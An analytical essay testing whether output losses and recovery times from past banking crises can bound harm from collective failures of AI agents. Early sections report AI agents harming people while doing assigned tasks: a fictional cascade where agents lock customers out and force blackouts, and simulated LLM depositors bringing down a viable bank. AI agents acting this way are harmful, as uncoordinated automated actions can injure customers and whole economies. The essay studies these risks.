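# Can past systemic crises bound the harm from collective failures among AI agents?

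## The argument from past crises, and what an upper bound would have to show

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a connected system until the system stops working, as when banks stop lending, a power grid stops delivering electricity, or factories stop getting parts. Financial crises, cascading blackouts and supply-chain breakdowns have all done lasting damage, and so far the societies that went through them have recovered. Many of these crises also seem to be emergent collective failures, breakdowns that arise from the interaction of many parties, none of which intended the outcome or could have caused it alone.

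This history bears on how much harm AI agents could do if many of them failed together. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction, and businesses are putting growing numbers of them to work in the same markets and on the same networks. An upper bound on the harm is a level that such a failure will not exceed, and it is much harder to establish than a worst case on record. People who argue from past crises treat the worst failures of banks, grids and supply chains as an upper bound when they conclude that AI agents should not do much worse.

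### A bank run, step by step

A bank run is a familiar example of an emergent failure. A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time but lends most of the money out for years. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built a simple model of this arrangement and found that it can settle in either of two ways.

Suppose a hundred people each deposit 1 unit in a bank. The bank's loans repay 1.5 for every unit lent if they run to term, but only 1 if the bank calls them in early, and the bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out 27.5, the remaining 72.5 grows to 108.75, and the 75 who waited get 1.45 each, more than they would have got by withdrawing. If everybody withdraws, the bank owes 110 but can raise only 100, so the last nine people in the queue get nothing. Once about 73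 of the 100 are withdrawing, waiting pays less than 1.1, even for someone who doesn't need the money early.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, even a bank with sound loans can fail if depositors' expectations shift, whatever the reason. Real runs can also be very quick. Depositors pulled more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and the bank failed the next day, according to remarks by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve that Fox Business reported in *Silicon Valley Bank*.

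*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts taken singly. A bank run fits this definition if the emphasis is on "taken singly", because studying one depositor would not reveal the run, even though someone who knows the payoffs and the number of depositors can predict it quite well. An outcome can therefore be predictable and still be emergent in the sense that matters here, which is that no single party intended it or had the power to produce it.

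A bank failure becomes a systemic crisis when the run spreads from bank to bank, the payment system stops working and production falls. In a speech quoted in Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness*, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, described the autumn of 2008 in roughly these terms, as a panic in which the providers of short-term funding ran on a whole set of institutions at once.

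### Why AI agents might fail together

AI agents could produce something similar by reacting to one another. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) imagines an outage at a cloud-computing firm. Customers' agents automatically rent servers from its rivals, whose own agents mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, and the jump in electricity demand leads agents at the power utilities to impose rolling blackouts. Each agent does the job its owner gave it. The story is fiction, but the mechanism is the same as the depositors'. In 77% of the baseline simulations in Fu, Xu and Ren's *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents playing depositors brought down a viable bank without being told to.

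Agents can also fail together without reacting to one another. When many of them run on the same underlying model, a single fault becomes what Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calls a common shock. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that such failures can be simultaneous with none of them causing another. This common-model dependence is more like a defective part fitted to every car than like a bank run.

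There is little direct experience of collective failures among AI agents. In February 2025, when it introduced *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation judged that most of the dynamics behind such failures had yet to appear. This makes it appealing to use evidence from past systemic crises instead.

### The bounding argument

Spelled out, the argument from past crises to a limit on the harm from AI agents needs five premises.

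1. Past systemic crises did large but limited harm, and societies recovered from them.
2. Those crises were emergent failures.
3. The worst of them so far is near the worst that failures of this kind can do.
4. What limited the damage then would limit it again.
5. Collective failures among AI agents are relevantly like these crises.

The conclusion is that a collective failure among AI agents would not do much more harm than the worst of those crises.

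This argument reconstructs what a person would have to accept for the comparison with past crises to yield an upper bound, and does not summarise any one author's position. Parts of it are familiar. For instance, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, liken systemic AI risk to the 2008 crisis, which is close to premise 5, but they draw no upper bound from it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a past crisis did a certain amount of harm, then crises can do at least that much, but concluding that they can't do much more requires a further reason. Premise 4 might provide one. If losses stopped spreading because of a backstop (a promise or action by a government, central bank or system operator), and if that backstop would work again, then there is a causal reason to expect a limit, in addition to the record of past crises that stayed within it.

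Johansmeyer (2024) makes a very similar argument about cyberattacks in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*. He counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with combined losses of $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars, compared with about $4.3 trillion from natural disasters between 1998 and 2021. He attributes the difference to how easily cyber damage can be undone, which he writes "appears to have created an upper limit for economic effect". A 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off 230,000 people for at most six hours, whereas Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without electricity for over a week. A companion piece, *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, opens by suggesting that the "big one" has probably already happened. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025),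 he adds four newer events with combined losses of $8–10 billion and maintains his view.

Johansmeyer dismisses a $3.5 trillion scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London because the loss would be more than ten times that of all cyber catastrophes of the past 25 years combined. It would be more than fifty times that of the largest, the MyDoom worm of 2004, at $66.6 billion. This shows that the scenario has no precedent, but it counts against the scenario's possibility only if 25 years was long enough to see something near the worst, which is premise 3 again. The data are also less reliable because, as Johansmeyer acknowledges, many of his loss estimates come from popular media and company blogs.

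Reversibility is the better argument because it identifies a mechanism, but it holds only while the damage stays in software. A cyberattack that wrecked electrical transformers would belong with the hurricanes in his comparison. Most of his events are also deliberate attacks rather than emergent failures. His work shows that people do reason this way and what a stronger version of the argument would look like, but he does not defend the bounding argument about AI agents.

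### Four things a past crisis can be used for

People cite past disasters for at least four purposes: to show what typically happens, to give a familiar size for comparison, to prove that harm can be at least that large, or to set an upper limit on how large harm can be. A figure that works well for one purpose can work badly for another.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, drew on history to estimate the monetary cost of twelve published scenarios in which humans lose control of AI systems. One scenario ends with "decades of economic dislocation" after people shut down a runaway network of automated production. For this they used the Great Depression as a benchmark. World GDP fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, and 15% of the 2025 figure of $111.3 trillion is $16.7 trillion. They consider this estimate extremely conservative because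 it counts only three years, while the scenario runs for decades.

In another scenario, AI security software locks administrators out of American hospitals, ports and banks. The low estimate of the cost, $1.28 trillion, scales Hurricane Sandy up to the whole country. The high estimate, $25.4 trillion, does the same with Hurricane Maria, which cost Puerto Rico $90 billion, or 87% of its GDP. Stix and colleagues call Maria their "upper bound", meaning the top of the range for this one scenario. They don't claim that it limits the harm AI could do, and four of their twelve scenarios end in human extinction.

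Besides a figure from past crises, an upper bound needs a stated measure of harm and a period, a reason why harm cannot exceed the stated level, and grounds for thinking that this reason still applies when the parties are AI agents. "Not much more" also needs a number. Ten times the $16.7 trillion above would exceed the world's annual output, so a tolerance that sounds modest can make the bound too loose to be useful.

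Some crisis losses do have an upper bound. In a bank run, depositors cannot lose more than they deposited, but this bound covers only their own losses. In Diamond and Dybvig's account, the damage to the economy comes from recalled loans and abandoned projects, and no bank's balance sheet limits that damage.

Even if past crises cannot bound the harm from a collective failure among AI agents, the world might still recover from one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates catastrophic risks, which reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who calls such a failure existential must explain how the disruption would lead to extinction or permanent loss despite the ways people could still survive and repair the damage.

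### Output, time and lives

Researchers usually measure crises by output loss, recovery time and excess deaths. Output loss is the gap between actual production and an estimate of what production would have been without the crisis, summed over a stated period and expressed as a share of one year's output. Recovery time is how long a stated measure takes to return to its pre-crisis level or, by a stricter test, its pre-crisis trend. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected without the crisis.

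The first two are ambiguous because each can be measured against several baselines. For example, a hypothetical economy might have produced 100 in the year before a crisis and been growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Actual output | Shortfall from pre-crisis level | Trend output | Shortfall from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 103.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 106.1 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 109.3 | 24.3 |
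| 4 | 90 | 10 | 112.6 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 115.9 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 119.4 | 19.4 |

The loss from this one slump can be measured in three ways. At its lowest point the economy is down 15%. The yearly shortfalls from the old level add up to 45% of a year's output, and the shortfalls from trend add up to 111%, with output still below trend in year 6. The last figure also depends on how much the economy is assumed to have grown without the slump, and it drops to 88% with a 2% trend. In a world economy of $111.3 trillion, the three measures give losses of $16.7 trillion, $50 trillion and $124 trillion. The $16.7 trillion that Stix and colleagues took from the Depression is the smallest of these measures, which counts the fall in output only once.

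Recovery time also depends on the test. The invented economy recovers in six years by the level test, but by the trend test it has not recovered, and it never will if it only resumes 3% growth. So whether "societies recovered", as premise 1 claims, can depend on which test the speaker had in mind.

Deaths need to be counted separately because money is a poor measure of the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues priced human extinction at $543.5 trillion, or about five years of world output, by averaging an older estimate with the total wealth of the world. They grant that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy for severity. On that scale, a ceiling on lost output would leave much uncertain about how many people could die.

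### Fast collapse, slow harm

A power grid can collapse in seconds and a bank in two days, but most of the harm from either builds up afterwards, in the hours or years before recovery. Systemic crises are slow in this sense. After Hurricane Ida, for example, the power went out quickly, and the harm built up while crews replaced poles.

Banking crises take longer to mend because a bank's knowledge of its borrowers is lost when it fails, according to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022). The bank knew what borrowers did with the money and what it takes to get it back, and other lenders cannot simply take over that knowledge. Rebuilding it can take many years, during which sound businesses struggle to borrow.

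AI may speed up the collapse. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) finds in a theoretical model that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* argues that stress can now unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks, so future crises will probably be more intense than any so far. If that is right, it is direct evidence against premise 3. Speed alone would shorten the part of a crisis in which the least harm occurs, but that is also when a central bank or a grid operator could step in, so speed threatens premise 4 as well.

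When recovery is slow, another shock can also hit before the system has recovered. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a hypothetical path on which survivable disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a modest disturbance triggers an irreversible collapse. A system on this path could have a perfect record of recovery until the final collapse, which is a reason to check how long recovery from each past crisis took and what condition the system was left in.

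## What the 2008 financial crisis cost and how long recovery took

The 2008 financial crisis started with losses on American home loans. During a long housing boom, lenders had made many subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), and banks had bundled them into securities that they sold to investors around the world. After the boom peaked around 2005 and house prices began to fall, borrowers who were struggling to pay could no longer refinance or sell their homes for enough to clear the debt. Foreclosures rose and the securities lost value. *Over the Cliff* (Mishkin, 2011) puts the losses on these securities by early 2008 at about $500 billion. Even a low estimate of the output the United States later lost is about twelve times that amount.

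### How the losses became a panic

Investment banks held many of these securities and funded them largely with short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. A common type of loan was the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. The lender wants collateral worth more than the loan, and the difference is called the haircut. In Mishkin's example, a firm borrows $100 million against $105 million of mortgage securities, a haircut of 5%. During the crisis, haircuts rose as high as 50%. By the same calculation, the firm could then borrow only $70 million against those securities and would have to find the other $30 million quickly.

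Firms raised the money by selling assets. Many sold the same kinds of asset at the same time, so prices fell, everyone's collateral lost value, and lenders raised haircuts again. A lender who refuses to renew a repo acts much like a depositor who joins a bank run, and for the same reason.

The first open sign of trouble came in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from some of its funds. Within two weeks, the gap between the interest rate banks charged one another and the rate on US government debt jumped from about 0.4 percentage points to 2.4. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns lost its short-term funding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve.

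Even then the damage looked containable. The US economy was still growing in the second quarter of 2008. On 8 September the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, expected unemployment to be 6.2% in 2009, but it peaked at 10%.

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy one week after that forecast. The next day two more institutions were in trouble. The insurer AIG had sold over $400 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when mortgage securities lose money, and its lenders stopped funding it until the Federal Reserve stepped in. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, which investors treat almost like a bank account. It held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay back a full dollar per share, and its shareholders withdrew 90% of its assets. Investors then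 rushed to withdraw money from other funds, and the assets of institutional money market funds dropped from $1.36 trillion in September to $0.97 trillion in October. Banks had relied on these funds for much of their borrowing, so they hoarded cash and stopped lending to each other.

Mishkin, who sat on the Federal Reserve's board until two weeks before Lehman failed, doubts that saving Lehman would have prevented the damage that followed. He compares the financial system in September 2008 to a slope ready for an avalanche, which some other failure might have set off.

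### From frozen credit to lost jobs

When banks have trouble funding themselves, loans become scarce and expensive, and households and firms that depend on credit spend less. Bernanke (2022), in *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations*, treats this as the main link between a financial crisis and a deep recession. The housing bust might also have caused a deep recession on its own, because households with heavy debts and shrinking wealth cut back. Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of the Financial Crisis*, finds that the recession was unusually severe mainly because of the panic, though household debt probably contributed to the initial downturn and the slow recovery. Gertler and Gilchrist (2018), in *What Happened*, find that household finances help explain why some regions lost more jobs than others, but that the disruption in banking was central to the national decline in employment.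 If these findings are right, most of the exceptional damage came from the systemic failure, and the 2008 recession is a fair measure of how much harm such a failure can cause.

American employers cut 8.7 million jobs, 6.3% of the total, according to *How Bad Was It?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, 2013), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The share of unemployed people who found work within a month fell from 26% before the recession to 17% by its end, and had recovered only to about 19% by mid-2013. Unemployment took about nine years from the start of the recession to return to normal, according to calculations in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (Fernald, Hall and colleagues, 2017).

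Household net worth fell by $16 trillion, or 24%, between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. This is a poor measure of what society lost, because a fall in house prices hurts owners but helps buyers. Most estimates of the cost therefore start from output, which misses some of the harm. A family that loses its home to foreclosure may be much worse off, but GDP barely changes because the house is still standing.

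### Adding up the lost output

Atkinson and colleagues estimate that the crisis cost the United States between 40% and 90% of one year's output. That is $6 trillion to $14 trillion in 2012 dollars, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The range is wide because it is uncertain what would have happened without the crisis.

Three estimates of the lost output use different assumptions about how output would have grown without the crisis. If output per person had kept growing at 2.1% a year, its average from 1984 to 2007, the loss would be 90% of a year's output. But the population is ageing, and extending the growth of output per working-age adult instead gives 72%. The lowest estimate, 51%, uses the CBO's estimate of potential output (the amount an economy can produce with normal use of its workers and equipment), adjusted to remove the effects of the recession. Oil prices also hit a record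 in 2008 and might have caused a mild recession even without the financial crisis. Subtracting the loss from that recession lowers the estimates to 77%, 59% and 39%.

The forecasting model behind all six figures forces the economy back to its old trend in the early 2020s. Atkinson and colleagues admit that this is optimistic if the recession damaged the economy's capacity. Returning to the highest trend would have required growth of more than 4% a year until the gap had nearly closed, but professional forecasters at the time expected only 2% to 3%. Using the forecasters' projections raises the loss to between 65% and 165% of a year's output, even though the count still stops in 2023.

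If output never returns to trend, the losses continue indefinitely, and their total value depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year that it lies in the future. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2018), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimates that the crisis persistently lowered American output by about 7%. Output per person was about $50,000 in 2007, so the loss is about $3,500 per person each year. At a discount rate of 5%, losing $3,500 every year forever is equivalent to losing $3,500 / 0.05 = $70,000 today.

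The $70,000 figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It is described as a lifetime loss, but it is the present value of losing $3,500 a year forever, discounted at 5%. Over 40 years, the total is about $60,000. At the 3.5% discount rate that Atkinson and colleagues use, the perpetual loss is $100,000. The calculation also holds the annual loss at $3,500, although 7% of a growing economy gets larger every year. If output per person grows by 2% a year, the $3,500 should be divided by 3% instead of 5%, which gives about $117,000. Combining the 3.5% discount rate with 2% growth gives about $233,000, and if the discount rate is no higher than the growth rate, the total is infinite. By contrast, doubling the discount rate to 7% only moves Atkinson and colleagues' range to 33–74%, because the losses they count eventually end. Any ceiling on lost output therefore depends heavily on whether the loss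 is temporary.

Atkinson and colleagues also estimated the crisis's cost from consumer spending, which requires no forecast of output. If people spend according to the income they expect over their lives, a lasting cut in spending shows how much poorer they think they have become. Spending per working-age adult on services and nondurable goods was 8.4% below its earlier trend, or about $5,000 a year. If that shortfall is permanent, it implies a loss of $15 trillion to $30 trillion, depending on the interest rate. They have less confidence in this figure because the housing boom may have pushed spending too high before the crisis and tight credit may have held it down afterwards.

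| Estimate | Loss, as a share of one year's US output | What it assumes about the years after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and colleagues, output | 40–90% | Output regains its old trend in the early 2020s |
| Atkinson and colleagues, with professional forecasts | 65–165% | Growth stays slow; the count stops in 2023 |
| Atkinson and colleagues, consumption | 100–190% | The cut in spending reflects lower expected lifetime income |
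| Barnichon and colleagues | 140% | Output stays 7% lower forever; 5% discount rate |

These figures exclude the rest of the world. Assuming a baseline of 3% growth, Atkinson and colleagues find that other countries lost a further $8.1 trillion by the end of 2012, though they are not sure that the crisis caused all of it. The estimates also measure only the losses that occurred despite very large government rescues.

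### How much of the shortfall the crisis caused

At the end of 2017, American GDP was about 12 percentage points below the path the CBO had projected in 2007. Barnichon and colleagues attribute 7 of those 12 points to the crisis.

To get this split, they use the excess bond premium, which is the extra interest that companies pay to borrow compared with the government, minus the part that compensates lenders for the risk of default. This measures how willing the financial sector is to bear risk. Using data from 1973 to 2006, they estimate how output usually responds when the premium rises for reasons that the state of the economy and monetary policy don't explain. They then run the model through 2007 and 2008 without these financial shocks. In that run, GDP falls by only 1.5%, about as much as in the 1991 recession, and returns close to its old trend within a few years.

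The result depends on letting bad and good shocks have different effects. A credit squeeze can stop firms from making profitable investments, but easy credit does little if there is nothing worth investing in. The full version of *Are the Effects of Financial Market Disruptions Big or Small?* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2020) reports a total gap of 10 points and a gap of 3 without the crisis, which again leaves 7 points attributable to it. For Britain the effect is about 8 points. In the paper's own model, bad shocks do large and lasting damage while good ones do very little. An earlier type of model, which assumes the two have equal and opposite effects, would average them and attribute only 1.3 points of the shortfall to the crisis.

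The model's estimates for this exercise use no data from the crisis itself, which is a strength. Adding the later data hardly changes them, and Barnichon and colleagues conclude that 2008 was a scaled-up version of earlier, much smaller shocks. This counts against the premise that the worst crisis so far is near the worst possible. If damage grows with the size of the shock, the harm in 2008 reflects how big that shock happened to be, and the model gives no sign of a level at which the damage would stop growing.

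Fernald and colleagues explain the same shortfall differently, arguing that the United States had a deep recession on top of a trend that was already slowing. They find that business output per person grew 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than in the three previous recoveries, for a total shortfall of 13.5%. Slow productivity growth accounts for about 7 points of this and a falling share of adults in the labour force for about 6. Using statistical tests, they date the productivity slowdown to early 2006 or before, and they suspect that the gains from information technology were running out. The baby boomers were also starting to retire, and forecasters had predicted before the crisis that this would reduce the share of adults in the labour force.

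The timing is good evidence that the crisis didn't start the slowdown, but weaker evidence that it didn't make the slowdown worse. Fernald and colleagues use the unemployment rate to remove the effects of the recession, so if the crisis had led firms to innovate less or workers to give up looking for jobs, their method would at first count this as part of the trend. They examine both possibilities and reject them, partly because the recessions of the early 1980s caused no comparable drop in labor force participation. However, Barnichon and colleagues find that after a bad financial shock, fewer new firms start up and research spending falls. They detect no effect on productivity within five years, although it could take longer to appear.

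The CBO's view lies in between. By the time Brookings published *The bad news in the CBO report*, the CBO had cut its projection of potential output in 2017 by about 9%, and it attributed about half of that to trends that predated the recession. The recession therefore accounts for at most 4 or 5 percentage points, which is not very far from 7. A permanent loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about 7% of output seems defensible. Even Fernald and colleagues accept that the temporary loss was very large.

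Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, question whether the lower projections are evidence of permanent damage. They show that official estimates of potential output behave much like a moving average of past output, so a long slump will lower them whether or not it has done lasting harm. For example, a change in interest rates affects GDP only temporarily, yet the estimates of potential output gradually follow GDP anyway. Using other methods, they find that the gap between what the United States could produce and what it did produce widened by 5 to 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2017. If they are right, enough demand could still have restored much of the lost output.

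### Whether the lost ground was regained

American GDP was still 12.7% below its pre-2008 trend in the first quarter of 2026, according to the investors' website Advisor Perspectives (2026). Extending an old growth rate for 18 years ignores the ageing of the population, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gap the crisis caused. But it is some evidence against the hope that the economy would catch up once demand was strong, even allowing for the pandemic in between. Recovery was also slow by the easier test of regaining the old level, with output per person in early 2013 still 1% below its pre-recession peak.

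The crisis also left governments with less room to respond to another. The Dallas Fed's *Bottom-line cost of 2007–09 financial crisis* (2013) warned that if a new downturn came while debts were high, the American government might have to choose between cutting its deficit in a contracting economy and borrowing even more. The euro area soon faced a new downturn. Its output fell from about 3.5% above potential in 2007 to a little more than 3% below it in 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Euro Area has a growth problem, Accessible Data* (2025). Output was nearly back to potential by 2011, but a government debt crisis then set off a second recession, and in 2013 output was again about 3% below potential.

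The euro area's second recession, in 2011–12, may also have done lasting damage. Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *The Euro Area has a growth problem*, find that the growth of potential output slowed after 2008, slowed further after the second recession, and had not returned to its earlier pace by the end of 2023. The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund find only the first slowdown. The longer version of the study, *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025), puts potential growth at 2.1% in 2008 and 1.6% at its next peak, just before the pandemic. By its estimates, potential growth reached 2% in late 2022 and fell to 0.95% by the third quarter of 2024.

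A lower growth rate is worse than a one-off loss because the gap keeps widening. An economy that grows at 1.6% a year instead of 2.1% is about 9% smaller after 20 years. It is unclear how much of Europe's slowdown goes back to 2008. *An investigation into the economic slowdown in the euro area* (de Soyres, Fisgin and colleagues, 2024) dates the recent weakness to around 2018 and points to structural problems that the pandemic and the loss of Russian energy made worse.

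## Output losses and recovery times across banking crises

The American output loss after 2007 was about average for a banking crisis in a rich country. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025. By its measure, the United States lost 30% of a year's output, and the median loss in high-income countries was 31.75%. Ireland's loss was more than three times as large as the American one relative to output, so the American figure is far too low to serve as a ceiling based on past crises.

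### How a crisis gets on the list

Laeven and Valencia count an event as a banking crisis if the banking system shows significant distress, such as runs, heavy losses or closures, and the government intervenes on a large scale. Large-scale intervention means at least three of these six measures:

- a freeze on deposits or a temporary closure of the banks
- the nationalisation of major banks
- spending of at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
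- emergency lending of at least 5% of the banks' deposits and foreign liabilities
- broad guarantees of the banks' debts
- purchases of bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP

A country qualifies on severe distress alone, without the three measures, if bad loans rise steeply to more than 20% of all loans, if banks with at least 20% of the system's assets close, or if restructuring the banks costs the government more than 5% of GDP. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds are a matter of judgement, and their 164 crises include borderline cases such as Switzerland in 2008.

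To measure output loss, they fit a smooth trend to up to 20 years of pre-crisis output and extend it at its average growth rate. They then add up the gaps between trend and actual output in the year the crisis starts and the next three years. They exclude later losses, which is one reason their US figure is lower than the 40–90% that Atkinson and colleagues estimated by counting losses into the 2020s.

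By their definition, a crisis ends in the last year before inflation-adjusted output and bank credit both grow for at least two years in a row. They cap the duration at five years because longer counts pick up more of the effects of other shocks, and they mark the crises that would have lasted longer. About two-thirds ended in less than five years.

### The largest losses and the typical ones

Kuwait's 1982 crisis had the largest loss, at 143% of a year's output, or an average of about 36% below trend for four years. The next largest were in Lebanon in 2019 (134%), the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1991 (130%), Equatorial Guinea in 2015 (122%) and Burundi in 1994 (121%). Losses exceeded a full year's output in ten crises, while about 40 crises show no loss. Kuwait's loss is thirteen times the median for low- and middle-income countries, which is 10.8%, and four and a half times the median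 for rich countries.

Kuwait's loss was already the largest in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018), which covered 151 crises up to 2017. That record has stood for four decades, which is some evidence that losses rarely go much higher. But the 2026 edition adds only 13 crises, and two of them, Lebanon's and Equatorial Guinea's, are among the five with the largest losses. The estimates also changed between the two editions. The loss for Ukraine's 2014 crisis fell from 93.2% to 75.5%, and the loss for Cyprus from 76.5% to 59.3%, so a gap of 20 points between two crises may not mean much.

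Laeven and Valencia suggest that rich countries lose more because their financial systems are larger and more of the economy depends on them. Timing also matters, because many of the rich countries' crises date from 2008, when world trade was weak, while poorer countries had often recovered with the help of strong export demand. Economic policy can't explain the difference, because it supported output more in rich countries. In the typical rich country, short-term interest rates dropped from about 5% to nearly zero and the government let its deficit grow. In poorer countries, interest rates typically rose and governments tightened their budgets, often because they could not borrow.

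Laeven and Valencia warn against attributing these losses to the banking crises alone. Most of the crises new to the 2026 edition started outside the banks, several of them with the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014. Burundi was in a civil war, so its 121% loss reflects both the war and the banking crisis, and would be a poor guide to how much harm a banking failure can do by itself. Ireland is a better candidate for the worst case because the crises of 2008 began in the financial sector, and its 108% loss is the largest among them.

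### Time to regain lost income

Recovery looks slower in Reinhart and Rogoff's *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), which covers 100 systemic banking crises between 1857 and 2013. The paper uses income per head, because a growing population can lift total output back to its old level while the average person is still poorer. Income per head fell by an average of 11.5% and took an average of 8.3 years (median 6.5) to regain its earlier peak. In 45% of the crises, and about two-thirds of the 35 worst, income started to fall again before it had regained the peak (a double dip).

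The deepest fall in income was 47%, in Chile after 1926, and the longest recovery was 31 years, in India after 1929. Both overlapped with the Depression, but Peru's income fell 32% after its 1983 crisis and took 25 years to recover. Many of the 100 crises came with a currency crash or a government default, so the caveat about Laeven and Valencia's figures applies here too.

Some of the recovery times are guesses. Twelve of the crises began in 2007 or 2008, and by 2013 only Germany and the United States had regained their peaks. For the other ten, Reinhart and Rogoff used IMF forecasts up to 2018 and assumed that any country still below its peak then would recover in 2019. If some countries took longer, the true average is above 8.3 years.

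Emerging economies suffered deeper falls than advanced ones, 14.8% against 9.6% on average, which reverses Laeven and Valencia's ranking. The two studies cover different countries and periods. They also measure losses differently, one as a fall from a peak and the other as a gap from a trend, so the same crisis can look mild by one measure and severe by the other.

| Crisis | Output loss over four years, Laeven and Valencia | Duration in years, Laeven and Valencia | Fall in income per head, Reinhart and Rogoff | Years to regain peak, Reinhart and Rogoff |
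|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1983 | 55% | 1 | 32% | 25 |
| Finland, 1991 | 70% | 5 | 12% | 8 |
| Thailand, 1997 | 109% | 4 | 14% | 6 |
| United States, 2007 | 30% | 5 | 5% | 6 |
| Ireland, 2008 | 108% | 5 or more | 13% | 12 (projected) |
| Italy, 2008 | 32% | 2 | 11% | 12 (projected) |
| Ukraine, 2008 | 0% | 3 | 14% | 8 (projected) |

An output loss measured from trend depends as much on the years before the crisis as on the crisis itself. Thailand regained its pre-crisis income in six years but still has one of the largest output losses on record, because it had been growing very fast and the loss is measured against a trend that extends that growth. Ukraine's income per head fell by 14%, yet its output loss is zero, probably because its economy had collapsed in the 1990s and the trend fitted to those years was low.

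Italy's crisis lasted two years by Laeven and Valencia's definition, because output and credit picked up after 2009. A second recession soon followed, and Reinhart and Rogoff treat the two recessions as one long slump.

### One slump, three durations

A hypothetical economy shows how far the tests can diverge even without a second recession. Its population is constant, its credit rises and falls with output, and its output grows at 2% a year until a crisis pushes output down for three years. Growth then returns to exactly 2%.

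| Year | Output | Growth | Pre-crisis trend | Gap from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 2.0% | 100.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 96.0 | −4.0% | 102.0 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 93.0 | −3.1% | 104.0 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 92.0 | −1.1% | 106.1 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 93.8 | 2.0% | 108.2 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 95.7 | 2.0% | 110.4 | 13.3% |
| 6 | 97.6 | 2.0% | 112.6 | 13.3% |
| 7 | 99.6 | 2.0% | 114.9 | 13.3% |
| 8 | 101.6 | 2.0% | 117.2 | 13.3% |
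| 20 | 128.8 | 2.0% | 148.6 | 13.3% |

The crisis lasts three years by Laeven and Valencia's test, because growth is positive in years 4 and 5. It lasts eight years by Reinhart and Rogoff's test, because output first passes 100 in year 8. It never ends by the trend test, because growth never rises above 2%.

The size of the loss also depends on the choice of window. Over the first four years the gaps add up to about 43% of a year's output, roughly a third more than the median for rich countries. Over ten years they add up to about 123%, more than all but three of Laeven and Valencia's four-year losses.

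Howard, Martin and Wilson, in *Are Recoveries from Banking and Financial Crises Really So Different?*, compared recessions in 59 countries since 1970 and measured growth from the lowest point of each recession instead of from the peak before it. They found that economies grew about as fast after banking and financial crises as after other recessions, leaving out the recession of 2008. Output took longer to regain its old level because it had fallen further. The evidence for rich countries is thin, since only 8 of their 116 recessions involved such a crisis. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2011), in *When Credit Bites Back*, studied more than 200 recessions in 14 advanced countries between 1870 and 2008 and found that output losses were also larger in those with a financial crisis.

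### Whether output ever catches up

If growth only returns to its normal rate after a crisis, output stays below its old trend. Cerra and Saxena made this case in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), where they found large and persistent falls in output after banking crises. In later work, which Laeven and Valencia cite, they argue that recessions of all types lead on average to permanent output losses. Laeven and Valencia's own data also show output well below its old trend after banking crises, especially in rich countries.

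However, measuring losses against the pre-crisis trend can overstate them. If a credit boom had pushed output above what the economy could sustain, a trend extended from the boom years will be too high. Growth may also have been about to slow for other reasons, as Fernald and colleagues argue for the United States.

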